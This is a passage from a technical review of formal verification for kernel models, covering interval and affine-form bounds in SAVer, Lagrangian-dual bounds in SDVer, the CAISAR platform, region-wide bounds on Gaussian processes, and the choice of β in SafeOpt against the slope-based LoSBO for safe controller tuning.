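Abstract interpretation evaluates the model once on a whole box of inputs and returns a range that contains every possible output, whereas an SMT solver searches for a violating input. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) applied abstract interpretation to kernel models with a C program named SAVer. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* found no other method for these models.

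SAVer checks whether a support vector classifier is robust, meaning that it gives every point in a small box around a given input the same label. A two-class classifier computes the same kind of kernel sum as SVR, then returns its sign as the label. SAVer computes a range that contains every value the sum can take over the box. If the range lies entirely above or below zero, the classifier is robust on that box. If the range contains zero, SAVer cannot tell whether the label changes somewhere in the box or the range is too wide. SAVer is therefore sound but not complete.

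### How a box passes through a kernel

With a linear kernel, SAVer first adds up the weighted support vectors, which leaves one weight per input. Each input then appears only once in the formula, so the computed output range is exact. The lowest output comes from the lower end of every input with a positive weight and the upper end of every input with a negative one, and the highest output comes from the opposite ends. When the range contains zero, the two input points that produce these outputs are a concrete counterexample.

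For a polynomial kernel (xᵢ·x + c)ᵈ, SAVer multiplies each input interval by the matching component of the support vector, adds the results and c, and raises the sum to the power d. For a Gaussian kernel, it subtracts the support vector, squares each difference, adds the squares, scales and negates the sum, and takes the exponential. The exponential is monotonic, so its values at an interval's endpoints give its exact range. SAVer then multiplies each kernel's interval by its coefficient and adds the products. It rounds outward, as iSAT3 does.

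Interval arithmetic loses precision when a variable appears more than once in an expression, as in the product (x−3)·(x−3) from the valve example. In a nonlinear kernel sum, every input appears once for each support vector. Ranzato and Zanella give an example with four support vectors, a quadratic kernel, and inputs x₁ from 4 to 6 and x₂ from 0 to 2. The true output stays between about 0.9 and 2.3, so the label never changes, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −9.2 to 12.7.

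### What affine forms keep

An affine form represents a quantity as a centre plus multiples of symbols that range from −1 to 1. In the example, x₁ becomes 5 + ε₁ and x₂ becomes 1 + ε₂. Every later expression uses the same symbols, so x₁ − x₁ is exactly zero. Adding affine forms or multiplying them by a constant loses no precision.

Squaring the dot product requires an approximation. For the support vector (8, 7), the dot product is 47 + 8ε₁ + 7ε₂, and its square is 2209 + 752ε₁ + 658ε₂ + (8ε₁ + 7ε₂)². The last term lies between 0 and 225, so the affine form replaces it with 112.5 ± 112.5. After the same step for the other three support vectors, the weighted sum is about 1.7 − 0.68ε₁, with an error of up to 0.88 and almost no dependence on ε₂. The output therefore lies between 0.1 and 3.3, which proves robustness. Ranzato and Zanella reach the same verdict, but their printed range is slightly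 narrower, 0.20 to 3.07, because their error terms cover only the corners of the box.

Ordinary affine arithmetic adds a new error symbol for every nonlinear operation, which would mean at least one per support vector. SAVer uses reduced affine forms, which merge all these errors into one term. This limits the length of each form to the number of inputs plus two, but errors from different kernels can no longer cancel, so they add up even when one kernel is subtracted from another.

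Affine forms are not always tighter than intervals. For (1 + 2x₁ − x₂)² − ¼(2 + x₁ + x₂)², with both inputs between −1 and 1, intervals give −4 to 16 and affine forms give −7 to 15. SAVer runs both analyses and keeps the overlap. The paper prints the affine range as −6 to 14, which misses the true value of 15 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1. Its calculation subtracts the two error terms, a mistake that would make a verifier unsound if its code did the same.

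The method also works on the earlier pair of Gaussian kernels of width 1, k₁ centred at 0 and k₂ at 0.1, whose difference for x between 0 and 1 is at most 0.005 but came out at 0.333 with intervals. The affine form of x is 0.5 + 0.5ε. Replacing each exponential with a straight line and an error band gives

k₁ = 0.849 − 0.211ε ± 0.073

k₂ = 0.882 − 0.175ε ± 0.070.

The difference is then at most −0.033 + 0.035 + 0.143 = 0.145. Nearly all the remaining slack comes from the error bands, which shrink roughly in proportion to the square of the box's width. For x between 0.9 and 1, intervals confine the difference to a range 0.12 wide, and affine forms confine it to a range about 0.004 wide.

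### The 2019 experiments on images

Ranzato and Zanella tested SAVer on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images). Each image has 28 by 28 grey pixels, so the models have 784 inputs, each scaled to between 0 and 1. Ranzato and Zanella trained classifiers on the first 1,000 to 60,000 images, using linear, Gaussian and polynomial kernels (degrees 2, 3 and 9). In the main test, every pixel could change independently by up to a fixed amount.

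SAVer's developers compared the share of the first 100 MNIST test images that SAVer proved robust with DeepPoly's results for two neural networks. DeepPoly is a verifier that also uses abstract interpretation, and they read its figures off published charts.

| Largest change per pixel | Gaussian kernel | Polynomial kernel, degree 9 | Network trained to resist attacks | Network with standard training |
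|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 98.9% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 97.8% | 95% | 50% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 96.7% | 80% | 10% |

A change of 0.03 is about 8 of 255 grey levels. The networks' low shares may be due to fragile models or loose bounds, and the comparison cannot show which.

The Gaussian figures also look better than those from a sample run in *SAVer*'s documentation. That run used a Gaussian model trained on 60,000 images and a change of 0.01. The model labelled 9,837 of the 10,000 test images correctly, but SAVer proved only 4,703 of them robust. The first test image was among the failures, so the run and the table cannot describe the same model and settings. The paper does not give the size of the training set used for its table.

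Analysis with intervals took a few milliseconds per image, and with affine forms it never took more than half a second. The time grows linearly with the number of support vectors and, for affine forms, slightly faster than linearly with the number of inputs. The sample run averaged 54 milliseconds per image.

SAVer proved a smaller share of images robust on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST. The share also fell as the training set grew, which Ranzato and Zanella attribute to overfitting. Another possible cause is that larger training sets usually produce more support vectors, and each adds approximation error to the bound.

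### A tighter bound from Lagrangian duality

Liu, Gu and Qin (2023), in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*, turn the question into the problem of minimising the kernel sum over the box, with its sign chosen so that positive values correspond to the original label. If the minimum is above zero, the label cannot change within the box. The exact minimum is generally hard to compute, so their verifier, SDVer, computes a lower bound on it.

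A simplified version of the idea can be tried on k₁ − k₂. Give each kernel its own copy of x and add a price p per unit of x to both:

k₁(x) − k₂(x) ≤ max [k₁(x) + px] − min [k₂(x) + px].

The maximum and minimum are taken separately over the interval from 0 to 1. The inequality holds for every p because the two terms in p cancel when the copies are equal. Setting p = 0 gives the interval bound of 0.333, while p = 0.33 lowers the bound to 0.061, which proves without splitting that the difference stays below 0.1. Affine forms gave a bound of 0.145, which was too loose to prove this in one pass.

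SDVer treats a Gaussian model as a neural network with two hidden layers, one that squares differences and one that takes exponentials. It assigns a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint linking one step to the next, which splits the problem into minimisations over a single variable, and then adjusts the multipliers with a gradient method. Any set of multipliers gives a valid bound, so SDVer can stop as soon as the bound is positive.

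Liu and colleagues compared SDVer with SAVer on two-class models that distinguish digit 0 from 1, digit 4 from 9, ankle boots from bags, and shirts from coats. They used the first 100 test images for each pair. Both tools verified the same share of images with linear kernels, where intervals are already exact. SDVer did as well or slightly better with polynomial kernels and clearly better with Gaussian ones.

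This precision probably makes the method slower than SAVer. Liu and colleagues report no running times and concede that their method has no speed advantage. They allowed up to 10.35 million iterations and ran the program on a graphics card, while SAVer needs one or two passes through the formula. They also do not describe any outward rounding, so a bound barely above zero would need a separate numerical check.

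### CAISAR: one specification, many provers

SAVer and SDVer each check one kind of property. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool that lets an engineer write a property once and send it to any of nine verification tools, including SAVer, several neural-network verifiers, and the SMT solvers Z3 and cvc5. CAISAR's specification language extends WhyML, the language of Why3, an established platform for proving ordinary programs correct.

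CAISAR translates a support vector classifier into a graph of basic operations. The graph combines the input with the support vectors, applies the kernel's nonlinear function, multiplies by the coefficients, adds the constant and tests the sign. With more than two classes, it does this for each pair of classes and counts the votes. Neural-network provers can process this graph because a neural network is also a graph of multiplications, additions and simple functions.

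CAISAR added full translation of support vector models in version 4.0, in June 2025, according to the change log in OCaml's *package caisar* (2025). Version 5.0, in December 2025, added Gaussian kernels to the graph format. It also added robustness properties that cover a whole input domain instead of the area around one point.

Alberti and colleagues tested the translation with PyRAT, a prover designed for neural networks, on a linear-kernel MNIST model from SAVer's developers. PyRAT and SAVer agreed on all ten images, of which eight were robust and two were not. SAVer took 35 to 53 milliseconds per image, while PyRAT, called through CAISAR, took 18.6 to 22.0 seconds, or 350 to 550 times as long. *Artifact for CAV submission 169* (2025), the software package for repeating the experiment, includes 100 images but uses ten by default. The agreement is some evidence that the translation is correct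 for linear kernels, but not for Gaussian kernels, where the approximations are much harder.

CAISAR can also include the scaling of raw sensor readings in the graph, so that the engineer can state limits in physical units. This can make verification slower. On ten properties of neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, PyRAT proved six when the inputs were already scaled, but only two when the graph included the scaling. It ran out of time on the rest.

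### From classifiers to control functions

The steps that bound the kernel sum apply unchanged to SVR, which uses the same formula but has no sign test or voting. The absence of voting helps precision because, as Ranzato and Zanella show, voting among pairs of classes can make a proof fail even when the analysis of every pair is exact. For an SVR model, the engineer compares the computed range directly with the permitted output range. The dual method is just as easy to apply to SVR. Minimising f gives a lower bound on the output, and minimising −f gives an upper bound.

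SAVer reads only classifier files, and the format described in OCaml's *package caisar* also groups support vectors by class. An engineer could work around this by writing the regression model as a classifier with a shifted constant. The valve controller satisfies f(x) ≥ −0.48 exactly when f(x) + 0.48 ≥ 0, so the constant becomes 0.98 instead of 0.5. Support vectors with positive coefficients can form one class and those with negative coefficients the other. If the verifier finds that every point in a box gets the positive label, the limit holds throughout that box.

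A limit on how much the output may change can apply around one fixed input x or across the whole operating region. For a fixed x, the analysis only needs to compare the output range over the box around x with f(x). For the whole region, it must bound f(x + d) − f(x) for every x in the region and every small shift d. Subtracting two separate intervals would ignore the fact that both terms share the same x, whereas affine forms preserve this link by using the same symbols for x in both terms.

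CAISAR's language can express such properties. One example by Alberti and colleagues requires the outputs of two neural networks to differ by at most 0.125 for all values of five inputs between 0 and 1. Every prover they tried on this example ran out of time. An engineer would need the same kind of property to compare a learned model with the controller or table it replaces.

Control functions also need different boxes from the image tests, which use tiny boxes in 784 dimensions. A control property usually covers the whole operating range of a few inputs. Analysing that range in one pass often gives bounds that are too loose, as in the valve example, so the verifier has to split it. Halving every input's range once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes for an image but only eight for a model with three inputs. SAVer already accepts arbitrary boxes from a file, so a short program could generate the smaller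 boxes and run SAVer on each.

When a model has few inputs, expanding its polynomial kernel sum before computing bounds, as with the quadratic kernel earlier, also tightens them. The four-vector example reduces to about −0.065x₁² − 0.028x₁x₂ + 0.069x₂² + 3.33. Plain interval arithmetic on this polynomial gives a lower bound above 0.6, compared with 0.1 from affine forms on the original sum. The number of terms grows quickly with the number of inputs, and a quadratic in the 784 pixels of an image has more than 300,000.

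There seems to be no published test of these methods on a control function. The experiments on support vector models by Ranzato and Zanella, Liu and colleagues, and Alberti and colleagues all used image classifiers, so the reported speeds and success rates are only a rough guide to verifying an SVR controller.

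## Bounding a Gaussian process over a whole region of inputs

To verify a Gaussian process regression model, a proof tool has to bound two functions, the mean μ(x) and the standard deviation σ(x). The methods for support vector models also work for the mean, which is a kernel sum too, but not for σ. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) bounds both functions over a box of inputs, to any accuracy the user chooses.

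An engineer may want to prove either of two statements about a region. The first is that the mean prediction stays within a range at every input. The mean is a fixed formula, so this statement is either true or false. The second is that, with a probability of at least 99%, say, a function drawn from the posterior stays within the range everywhere in the region. Bounds on μ and σ are mostly enough to prove the first statement, but the second also depends on how the function's values at different inputs vary together.

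### Straight lines around each kernel term

Each Gaussian kernel in the mean depends only on the squared distance from x to one training point. Let φᵢ be that squared distance divided by 2s², so that the kernel value is exp(−φᵢ). Over a box, φᵢ covers an interval, and the algorithm bounds exp(−φ) on that interval with a tangent from below and a secant from above, as in MathSAT's method. To bound the mean from below, it uses the tangent at the interval's midpoint for terms with positive coefficients and the secant for terms with negative ones.

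Adding up the lines gives a weighted sum of squared distances. However many training points there are, this simplifies to a sum of parabolas, one per input variable. The parabolas share no variables, so the algorithm can minimise each one exactly and add the minimums. For a Gaussian kernel, computation time grows linearly with the number of training points and input variables.

The valve controller f(x) = 2·exp(−(x−1)²) − exp(−(x−3)²) + 0.5 shows the effect. Over the range from 0 to 4, the tangent and the secant give

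f(x) ≥ −0.378 + 0.111(x−3)² − 0.022(x−1)².

The right-hand side has a minimum of −0.489, which is slightly too low to prove the limit of −0.48. Cutting the range at x = 2 raises the bound to −0.474 on the upper half and to above 0.7 on the lower half, so two boxes prove the property. Halving with plain intervals needed six boxes. For the difference between two kernels centred at 0 and 0.1, which never exceeds 0.005 between 0 and 1, one pass gives a bound of 0.022, compared with 0.333 from intervals and 0.145 from affine forms.

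The same construction covers periodic kernels, Matérn kernels (which allow rougher functions than the Gaussian), and sums and products of kernels. Where a kernel's curve is partly convex and partly concave, the algorithm bounds each part and merges the bounding lines. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018) had already derived the bound on the mean in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*. Their formula is the one to implement, because the 2021 version, as printed, omits the coefficients and has a sign error.

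### Bounds on the variance

The variance is σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀMk(x), with M = (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹. Patanè and colleagues replace the vector of kernel values k(x) with unknowns r. Linear constraints, built from the same tangents and secants, relate each unknown to x. The largest variance then corresponds to the smallest value of rᵀMr. Minimising rᵀMr is a convex quadratic programme, so any local minimum is also a global one, and standard software can solve it.

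Finding the smallest variance means maximising rᵀMr, which is NP-hard to do exactly. Patanè and colleagues therefore compute a safe bound instead. They rotate the coordinates along the eigenvectors of M, which turns rᵀMr into a sum of separate squares. They then find the range of each rotated variable with two linear programmes, replace each square with a straight line, and solve one more linear programme to get the bound. With N training points, each box requires 2N + 1 linear programmes.

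Solving for all kernel values together avoids most of the cancellation that makes interval arithmetic's bounds too loose. In the earlier example with training points at 0 and 0.1, the true variance at inputs between them ranges from 0.0050 to 0.0066. One interval pass gave bounds of −0.66 and 0.67, while the two programmes give 0.0042 and 0.0075 without splitting the interval.

This precision requires a lot of computation. For 1,000 training points and ten inputs, the quadratic programme has 12,010 variables, and its worst-case solution time grows with the cube of that number. The lower bound also requires solving 2,001 linear programmes. Properties that involve only the mean do not require these calculations. To prove that μ(x) + 2σ(x) stays below a limit, an engineer can check that the upper bound on the mean plus twice the square root of the upper bound on the variance is below that limit.

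### Splitting the box until the bounds meet

To find the minimum of the mean over a region, the algorithm keeps a list of boxes and repeats the following steps:

1. Take the box with the lowest lower bound.
2. Compute new bounds on it from the relaxed kernel terms.
3. Evaluate the model at a point in the box. The true minimum cannot be higher than this value.
4. If the gap between the two numbers exceeds the tolerance, cut the box in half along a randomly chosen input and return both halves to the list.

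The true minimum always lies between the lowest bound on the list and the lowest value found so far, so the user can stop at any time and still have a valid result. To prove that the output stays above a limit, the search can stop as soon as every box has a lower bound above that limit, which may happen long before the minimum is known precisely.

The convergence proof uses the fact that the straight lines fit more closely as a box gets smaller. Each φᵢ then covers a shorter interval, where a tangent or secant is closer to a smooth curve. Because the coefficients of the N terms are fixed, the weighted sum of their errors goes to zero. For any tolerance ε, the gap is therefore smaller than ε in all boxes below some size, and the region holds only finitely many boxes of that size. The argument needs every side of a box to shrink eventually, which random cuts achieve with probability one and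 always cutting the longest side would guarantee.

As with other methods that split the input region, the worst-case number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary within the region.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, so an implementation also needs outward rounding or a margin for numerical error.

### What the experiments measured

Patanè and colleagues ran all their experiments on classifiers. Gaussian process classification passes the process's value through an S-shaped function to obtain a class probability, which depends on both the process's mean and its variance. The algorithm bounds the smallest and largest class probability over a box around a test point, usually to within 0.01.

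The simplest dataset was synthetic, with two inputs and 1,000 training points. A spam filter used 11 features of each email. The image models distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s, or T-shirts from shirts, and each trained on 1,000 images of 14 by 14 pixels. Only a few salient pixels could vary in the images, because varying all 196 would have been too slow. Test accuracy ranged from 90% for the clothing to 98% for the digits and the synthetic data.

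*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2020) reports how long an earlier version of the algorithm took on a laptop, using the first 50 test images of 3s and 8s. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and the tolerance was 0.025. When each selected pixel could change by up to 0.25 in either direction, the average time rose from under 5 seconds to almost 250 seconds once more than seven pixels were selected. With changes of up to 0.125, ten pixels took a few seconds. At a tolerance of 0.01, five pixels took under two seconds on average, even with changes of up to 0.25.

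These computation times depend strongly on the size of the region as well as the number of inputs. A controller with three inputs is well within the number tested, but even the larger boxes covered at most half of each input's range.

The algorithm also found failures that a gradient-based attack missed. For one synthetic point and one image of an 8, the bounds proved that some inputs changed the label, but the attack found none. Near the synthetic point, the gradient pointed away from the decision boundary, so following it could not lead to such an input.

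Patanè and colleagues give a theorem for regression but no experiments. They call a regression model δ-robust at an input x* if the mean at every point of the surrounding box differs from μ(x*) by at most δ. Checking this requires only the bounds on the mean, so they expect regression to be much faster than classification. This is plausible given how much computation the variance programmes need.

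### More accurate posteriors and greater robustness

In classification the exact posterior is not Gaussian, so software approximates it. The Laplace method fits a Gaussian around the posterior's peak, while expectation propagation (EP) adjusts the mean and variance more globally and is usually more accurate. Patanè and colleagues compared the two on 50 test points per dataset. They measured robustness by the spread between the highest and lowest class probability over a box of inputs, where a smaller spread means a more robust model. EP models were about five times as robust as Laplace models on the synthetic data and the digits, and the difference was smallest on the spam data.

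Blaas and colleagues checked the accuracy of both approximations against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that they treated as the reference. The average distances from it were:

| Dataset | Laplace | EP |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, two inputs | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Spam | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

The more accurate approximation was also more robust on all three datasets, and the difference on both measures was smallest for spam. Robustness also rose as the hyperparameter search increased from 10 to 40 to 100 steps. The pattern is consistent, but it comes from only two approximations on three datasets. It does not make robustness a sign of accuracy, because a model that returned a probability of 0.5 for every input would be perfectly robust but useless.

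In ordinary regression with Gaussian noise and fixed hyperparameters, the posterior can be computed exactly, so the comparison between Laplace and EP has no direct counterpart. Poorly chosen hyperparameters can still reduce accuracy, as can a sparse approximation, which summarises a large training set by a smaller set of inducing points.

Sparse models have formulas of the same form as full ones, so the algorithm applies to them without change and relaxes only one kernel term per inducing point. Patanè and colleagues tested three sparse methods (FIC, VAR and DTC) on image classifiers with 250 to 7,500 training images and 100 to 500 inducing points. More training images generally made the FIC and VAR models more robust, although VAR became numerically unstable above 2,500 images and lost some of its gain in robustness. DTC models became slightly less robust on digits and stayed about the same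 on clothing. The number of inducing points had little effect on robustness.

This suggests deploying the sparse model itself in the controller and verifying that model, because a proof about a sparse approximation does not cover the full model, whose predictions differ.

### Global optimisers and larger training sets

Design engineers also minimise Gaussian processes over a box, for example to find the best operating point of a chemical plant that the model approximates. Optimisers that guarantee a global minimum compute the same kind of lower bound as a verifier.

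The survey *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded* (2022) notes that most earlier work used full-space formulations, which give the solver every intermediate quantity as a separate variable. The number of variables then grows with the number of training points. *Global optimization of Gaussian processes* (Schweidtmann, Bongartz and colleagues, 2020) uses a reduced-space formulation, in which the solver, MAiNGO, treats only the model's inputs as variables and splits only their ranges. MAiNGO propagates convex lower bounds and concave upper bounds, called McCormick relaxations, through the formulas for the mean and variance. The paper reports speedups of several orders of magnitude over the full-space approach, with larger gains as the number of training points increases. MAiNGO also accepts constraints on the mean and variance, so an engineer could combine a Gaussian process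 with equations for the rest of a system.

Large training sets remain difficult because every kernel term adds some slack to the bound. Tang, Kudva and colleagues (2026) address this with PALM-Mean in *An Efficient Spatial Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for Global Optimization*. A single secant can lie far above the kernel's curve, which loosens the bound most for terms with negative coefficients. Several short line segments follow the curve more closely but make each subproblem larger. PALM-Mean therefore uses segments only for the terms that matter most in the current box and bounds the rest in closed form. Tang and colleagues report that it scales better than general-purpose global solvers, particularly with many training points. It bounds the mean but not the variance, and the worst-case dependence on the number of inputs remains.

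Another approach replaces the kernel with a piecewise-linear approximation, which makes the optimisation easier but changes the function. The result is the exact minimum of the approximate model, so using it in a proof about the original model also requires a bound on the difference between the two models over the whole region.

### A probability for the whole region

If μ(x) + 2σ(x) stays below a limit at every input, then at any single input, a function drawn from the posterior is below the limit with probability at least 97.7%. As with the error bands described earlier, the probability that the function stays below the limit everywhere can be much lower.

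Cardelli and colleagues illustrate the gap between safety at each input and safety at all inputs with ten inputs, at each of which the value is safe with probability 0.85. The probability that all ten values are safe is 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.197, if they are independent, but 0.85 if they always move together. The mean and standard deviation at each input can be identical in the two cases, so the bound must also use the covariance between inputs to distinguish them.

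It does so through the Borell–TIS inequality, which concerns the maximum of a Gaussian process over a region. For a process X with mean zero,

P(max X > E[max X] + r) ≤ exp(−r²/2v),

where v is the largest variance in the region. Once the expected maximum is known, the maximum exceeds it by a given amount no more often than this simple formula allows. Dudley's entropy integral bounds the expected maximum. It measures the distance between two inputs by the standard deviation of the difference between the function's values there, then counts how many small balls are needed to cover the region at each scale. Inputs whose values move together are close in this sense and add little.

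Cardelli and colleagues use both results to bound the probability that a function drawn from the process falls more than δ below f(x*) somewhere in a box around x*. They subtract from δ the largest possible fall in the mean and the Dudley bound on the expected maximum. The method gives a result only if the remainder η is positive. The probability is then at most exp(−η²/2ξ), where ξ is the largest variance of f(x*) − f(x) in the box.

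Their regression example has two inputs and 128 training points. They compared the bound with 10,000 sampled functions, each evaluated at 2,025 grid points, in two boxes extending 0.1 either side of their centres. The bound was closer to the sampled frequency around the origin, where the mean was flat and the variance low, than around (3, 3), where the mean changed quickly and the variance was high. The sampled frequency is too low because a function can cross the limit between grid points.

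The bound can be very loose. For a model with one input, consider an interval of length D centred on x*. If the drawn functions are nearly straight lines there, with slopes of standard deviation K, the expected maximum fall is about 0.4KD, but the Dudley term in the theorem is about 8.1KD, some twenty times as much. Most of the excess comes from a constant factor of 12 in front of the integral. The theorem may therefore fail to prove a property that holds with high probability but has a small margin.

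Some later statements of the bound don't give a value for that constant. *Robust Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference via Sampling-Based Adaptive Active Learning (SALE)* (2026) refers only to a "universal constant", which is enough for a theoretical result but not for calculating a safety margin.

Control researchers have begun to use these region-wide bounds. Devonport (2023), in *Contributions to the Statistical Foundation of Data-driven Control*, applies the theory of Gaussian process maxima to find starting states from which an uncertain system settles with high probability. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) scales the model's deviation from its mean so that its variance never exceeds 1. With probability at least 1 − Δ, the largest scaled deviation is then at most its expected value plus √(2 ln(1/Δ)). For Δ = 5%, this adds 2.45 standard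 deviations to the expected maximum, whereas a one-sided 95% bound at a single input is 1.64 standard deviations in total. The probability is over functions drawn from the posterior, so it applies to the physical system only if the prior and noise model describe that system well.

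## SafeOpt and the error between a learned model and the truth

SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes controllers on running machines, uses a learned model to decide which settings are safe to try. At every step, it therefore relies on an error bound that limits how far the model can be from the real plant. Bounds on μ and σ do not limit this error.

### How SafeOpt tunes a controller

Let x be a controller setting, such as a gain, and let f(x) be a score for how well the closed loop performs with it. Each test runs the plant and returns a noisy measurement y of f(x). The engineer chooses a threshold h and treats any setting with f(x) < h as unsafe. The task is to find a setting with a high score without testing an unsafe one.

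Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in 2015. Its basic idea is to test only where a Gaussian process indicates safety with high probability, which *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2026) still describes as the common approach. Researchers have applied SafeOpt or its variants to quadrotor controllers, deep brain stimulation and a particle accelerator.

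The engineer has to supply at least one safe setting and a limit L on how fast the score can change with the setting. SafeOpt then repeats four steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the scores so far and compute a lower limit μ(x) − βσ(x) and an upper limit μ(x) + βσ(x) for every setting, keeping the tightest limits found in any round.
2. Add a setting to the safe set if the lower limit at some safe setting, minus L times the distance between the two, is at least h.
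3. Within the safe set, find the settings that could still be the best one and those whose test could enlarge the set.
4. Test whichever of these has the widest interval.

Suppose h = 1, L = 2 and the lower limit at x = 0.5 is 1.6. The score can fall by at most 0.6 within a distance of 0.3, so every setting from 0.2 to 0.8 is safe. If the true score at 0.5 is only 1.2, this conclusion does not follow, and SafeOpt may test a setting that damages the machine.

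### A formula for β

SafeOpt's guarantee therefore needs a β for which

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x)

holds at all settings and in all rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, prove that this is true for

β = B + R·√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

B is an upper bound on the RKHS norm of f, for a kernel with k(x, x) ≤ 1. The noise must have zero mean and tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Zero-mean noise bounded by ±R also qualifies. The information gain γ is the most information about f that the same number of measurements could have given, for any choice of inputs. For a Gaussian kernel, γ grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of measurements.

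With B = 2, R = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.01, the square root is 5.59 and β is about 2.56. Raising B to 6 raises β to about 6.56. Changing the failure probability δ has far less effect. Lowering it from 0.01 to one in a million raises β only from 2.56 to 2.70. An engineer who assumes B = 2 when the true norm is 6 therefore gets intervals less than half as wide as the formula requires, and a smaller δ barely widens them.

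The theorem also requires the regression to use a noise variance slightly above 1, however small the real noise is. *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2024) points out that this inflates σ(x). If the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.01, one measurement lowers σ at the measured input from 1 to 0.10. With a noise variance of 1, the same reduction takes 100 measurements at that input.

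A less widely used formula avoids this restriction. It follows from results in a doctoral thesis that Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori published in 2012. Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, give it as

β = B + (R/√λ)·√(2 ln(√det(I + K/λ) / δ)),

where K is the matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs and λ is the noise variance used in the regression, which the engineer may choose. The determinant comes from the actual data, so nobody has to work out a worst-case information gain. After a single measurement with B = 2, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound on the error at the measured input is 1.64 for λ = 1 and 0.57 for λ = 0.01. In the second case β is larger, at 5.72, but σ shrinks by more.

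### Guessed values of β

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, knew of no SafeOpt implementation that computed β from a theorem. Published versions set it to 2, 3 or 4. The even older formula in the original analysis of SafeOpt helps explain why. In round t it gives β = √(2B² + 300γ ln³(t/δ)), which is about 1,530 for the numbers above in round 100 and makes the intervals too wide to tune any controller.

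Several teams have reported success with a guessed value of β, but guessing voids the guarantee because the proof covers only values at least as large as the formula's. The engineer also cannot adjust β by trial and error, since every trial runs on the real machine.

Fiedler and colleagues measured the consequences on 100 synthetic functions with a known RKHS norm of 10. They drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each function. With β = 2, the function lay partly outside the band for 27% of the data sets on average, and this rate varied widely between functions.

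They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 tests per run and a failure probability δ of 0.01. They compared β = 2 with the computed β for three values of B, and with LoSBO, an alternative they propose. They measured performance as the final setting's score as a share of the range from the safety threshold to the best possible score.

| Method | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
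|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The average failure rate for B = 2.5 is below the permitted 1%, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and on the worst one it failed in more than 13% of runs. Overestimating B is safe but can prevent exploration. Two thirds of the runs could not begin to explore with B = 20, and 30% could not even with the correct B.

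The kernel must be correct as well as the norm. When the regression used a length-scale four times too long, Fiedler and colleagues report violations in 12.57% of all runs and in 9.43% for the worst function. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the average rate across functions cannot exceed the rate for the worst one, but both are far above 1%.

### LoSBO: safety from a slope limit

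LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization) keeps the Gaussian process for choosing promising settings but not for deciding which ones are safe. That decision uses the measured scores, the slope limit L and a limit E on the size of the measurement error. After a test at x returns y, LoSBO adds every setting x′ for which

y − E − L·|x − x′| ≥ h.

The true score at x is at least y − E, and the true score at x′ can be lower than that by at most L times the distance between x and x′. If the safety threshold h is 1, L = 2, E = 0.1 and a test returns 1.8, every setting within 0.35 of the tested one is safe. This is certain, not just probable, if L and E are correct. A bad kernel, length-scale or β can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe, so the engineer can adjust them freely during tuning.

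The original SafeOpt already needs L, so LoSBO replaces the assumption about B with one about E. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers can judge a slope limit from physics or a detailed simulation, but have no comparable way to judge an RKHS norm. Estimating L by experiment would not solve the problem, because the experiments would themselves have to be safe.

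Assuming a limit E on the noise is a strong assumption, because no finite E is certain to hold if the noise is Gaussian. With E at three standard deviations, the chance that at least one of 20 readings is too high by more than E is about 2.7%. Fiedler and colleagues also suggest doubling E in practice. Near the edge of the safe set, noise can push a reading below h when the true score is above it, and this false alarm might trigger an emergency stop.

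The table shows LoSBO's results under favourable conditions. Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function on a fine grid and added 10%, which an engineer cannot do when the plant is unknown. All the functions had one input. SafeOpt's proof that the search will eventually find the best setting it can safely reach does not apply to LoSBO, although they saw no run fail for this reason.

SafeOpt and LoSBO both search a grid of settings, which becomes impractical beyond about three parameters. A variant, LoS-GP-UCB, avoids the grid. LoSBO's safe set is a union of balls around the tested settings, so the variant can search each ball with an ordinary gradient method. Fiedler and colleagues tried it on test functions with two, six and ten inputs. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between RWTH Aachen University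 and the car-parts supplier ZF, applies the slope-based approach to vehicles.

### What each kind of error bound assumes

The same kinds of bound appear wherever a controller or a safety proof uses a learned model of a plant. They differ in their assumptions:

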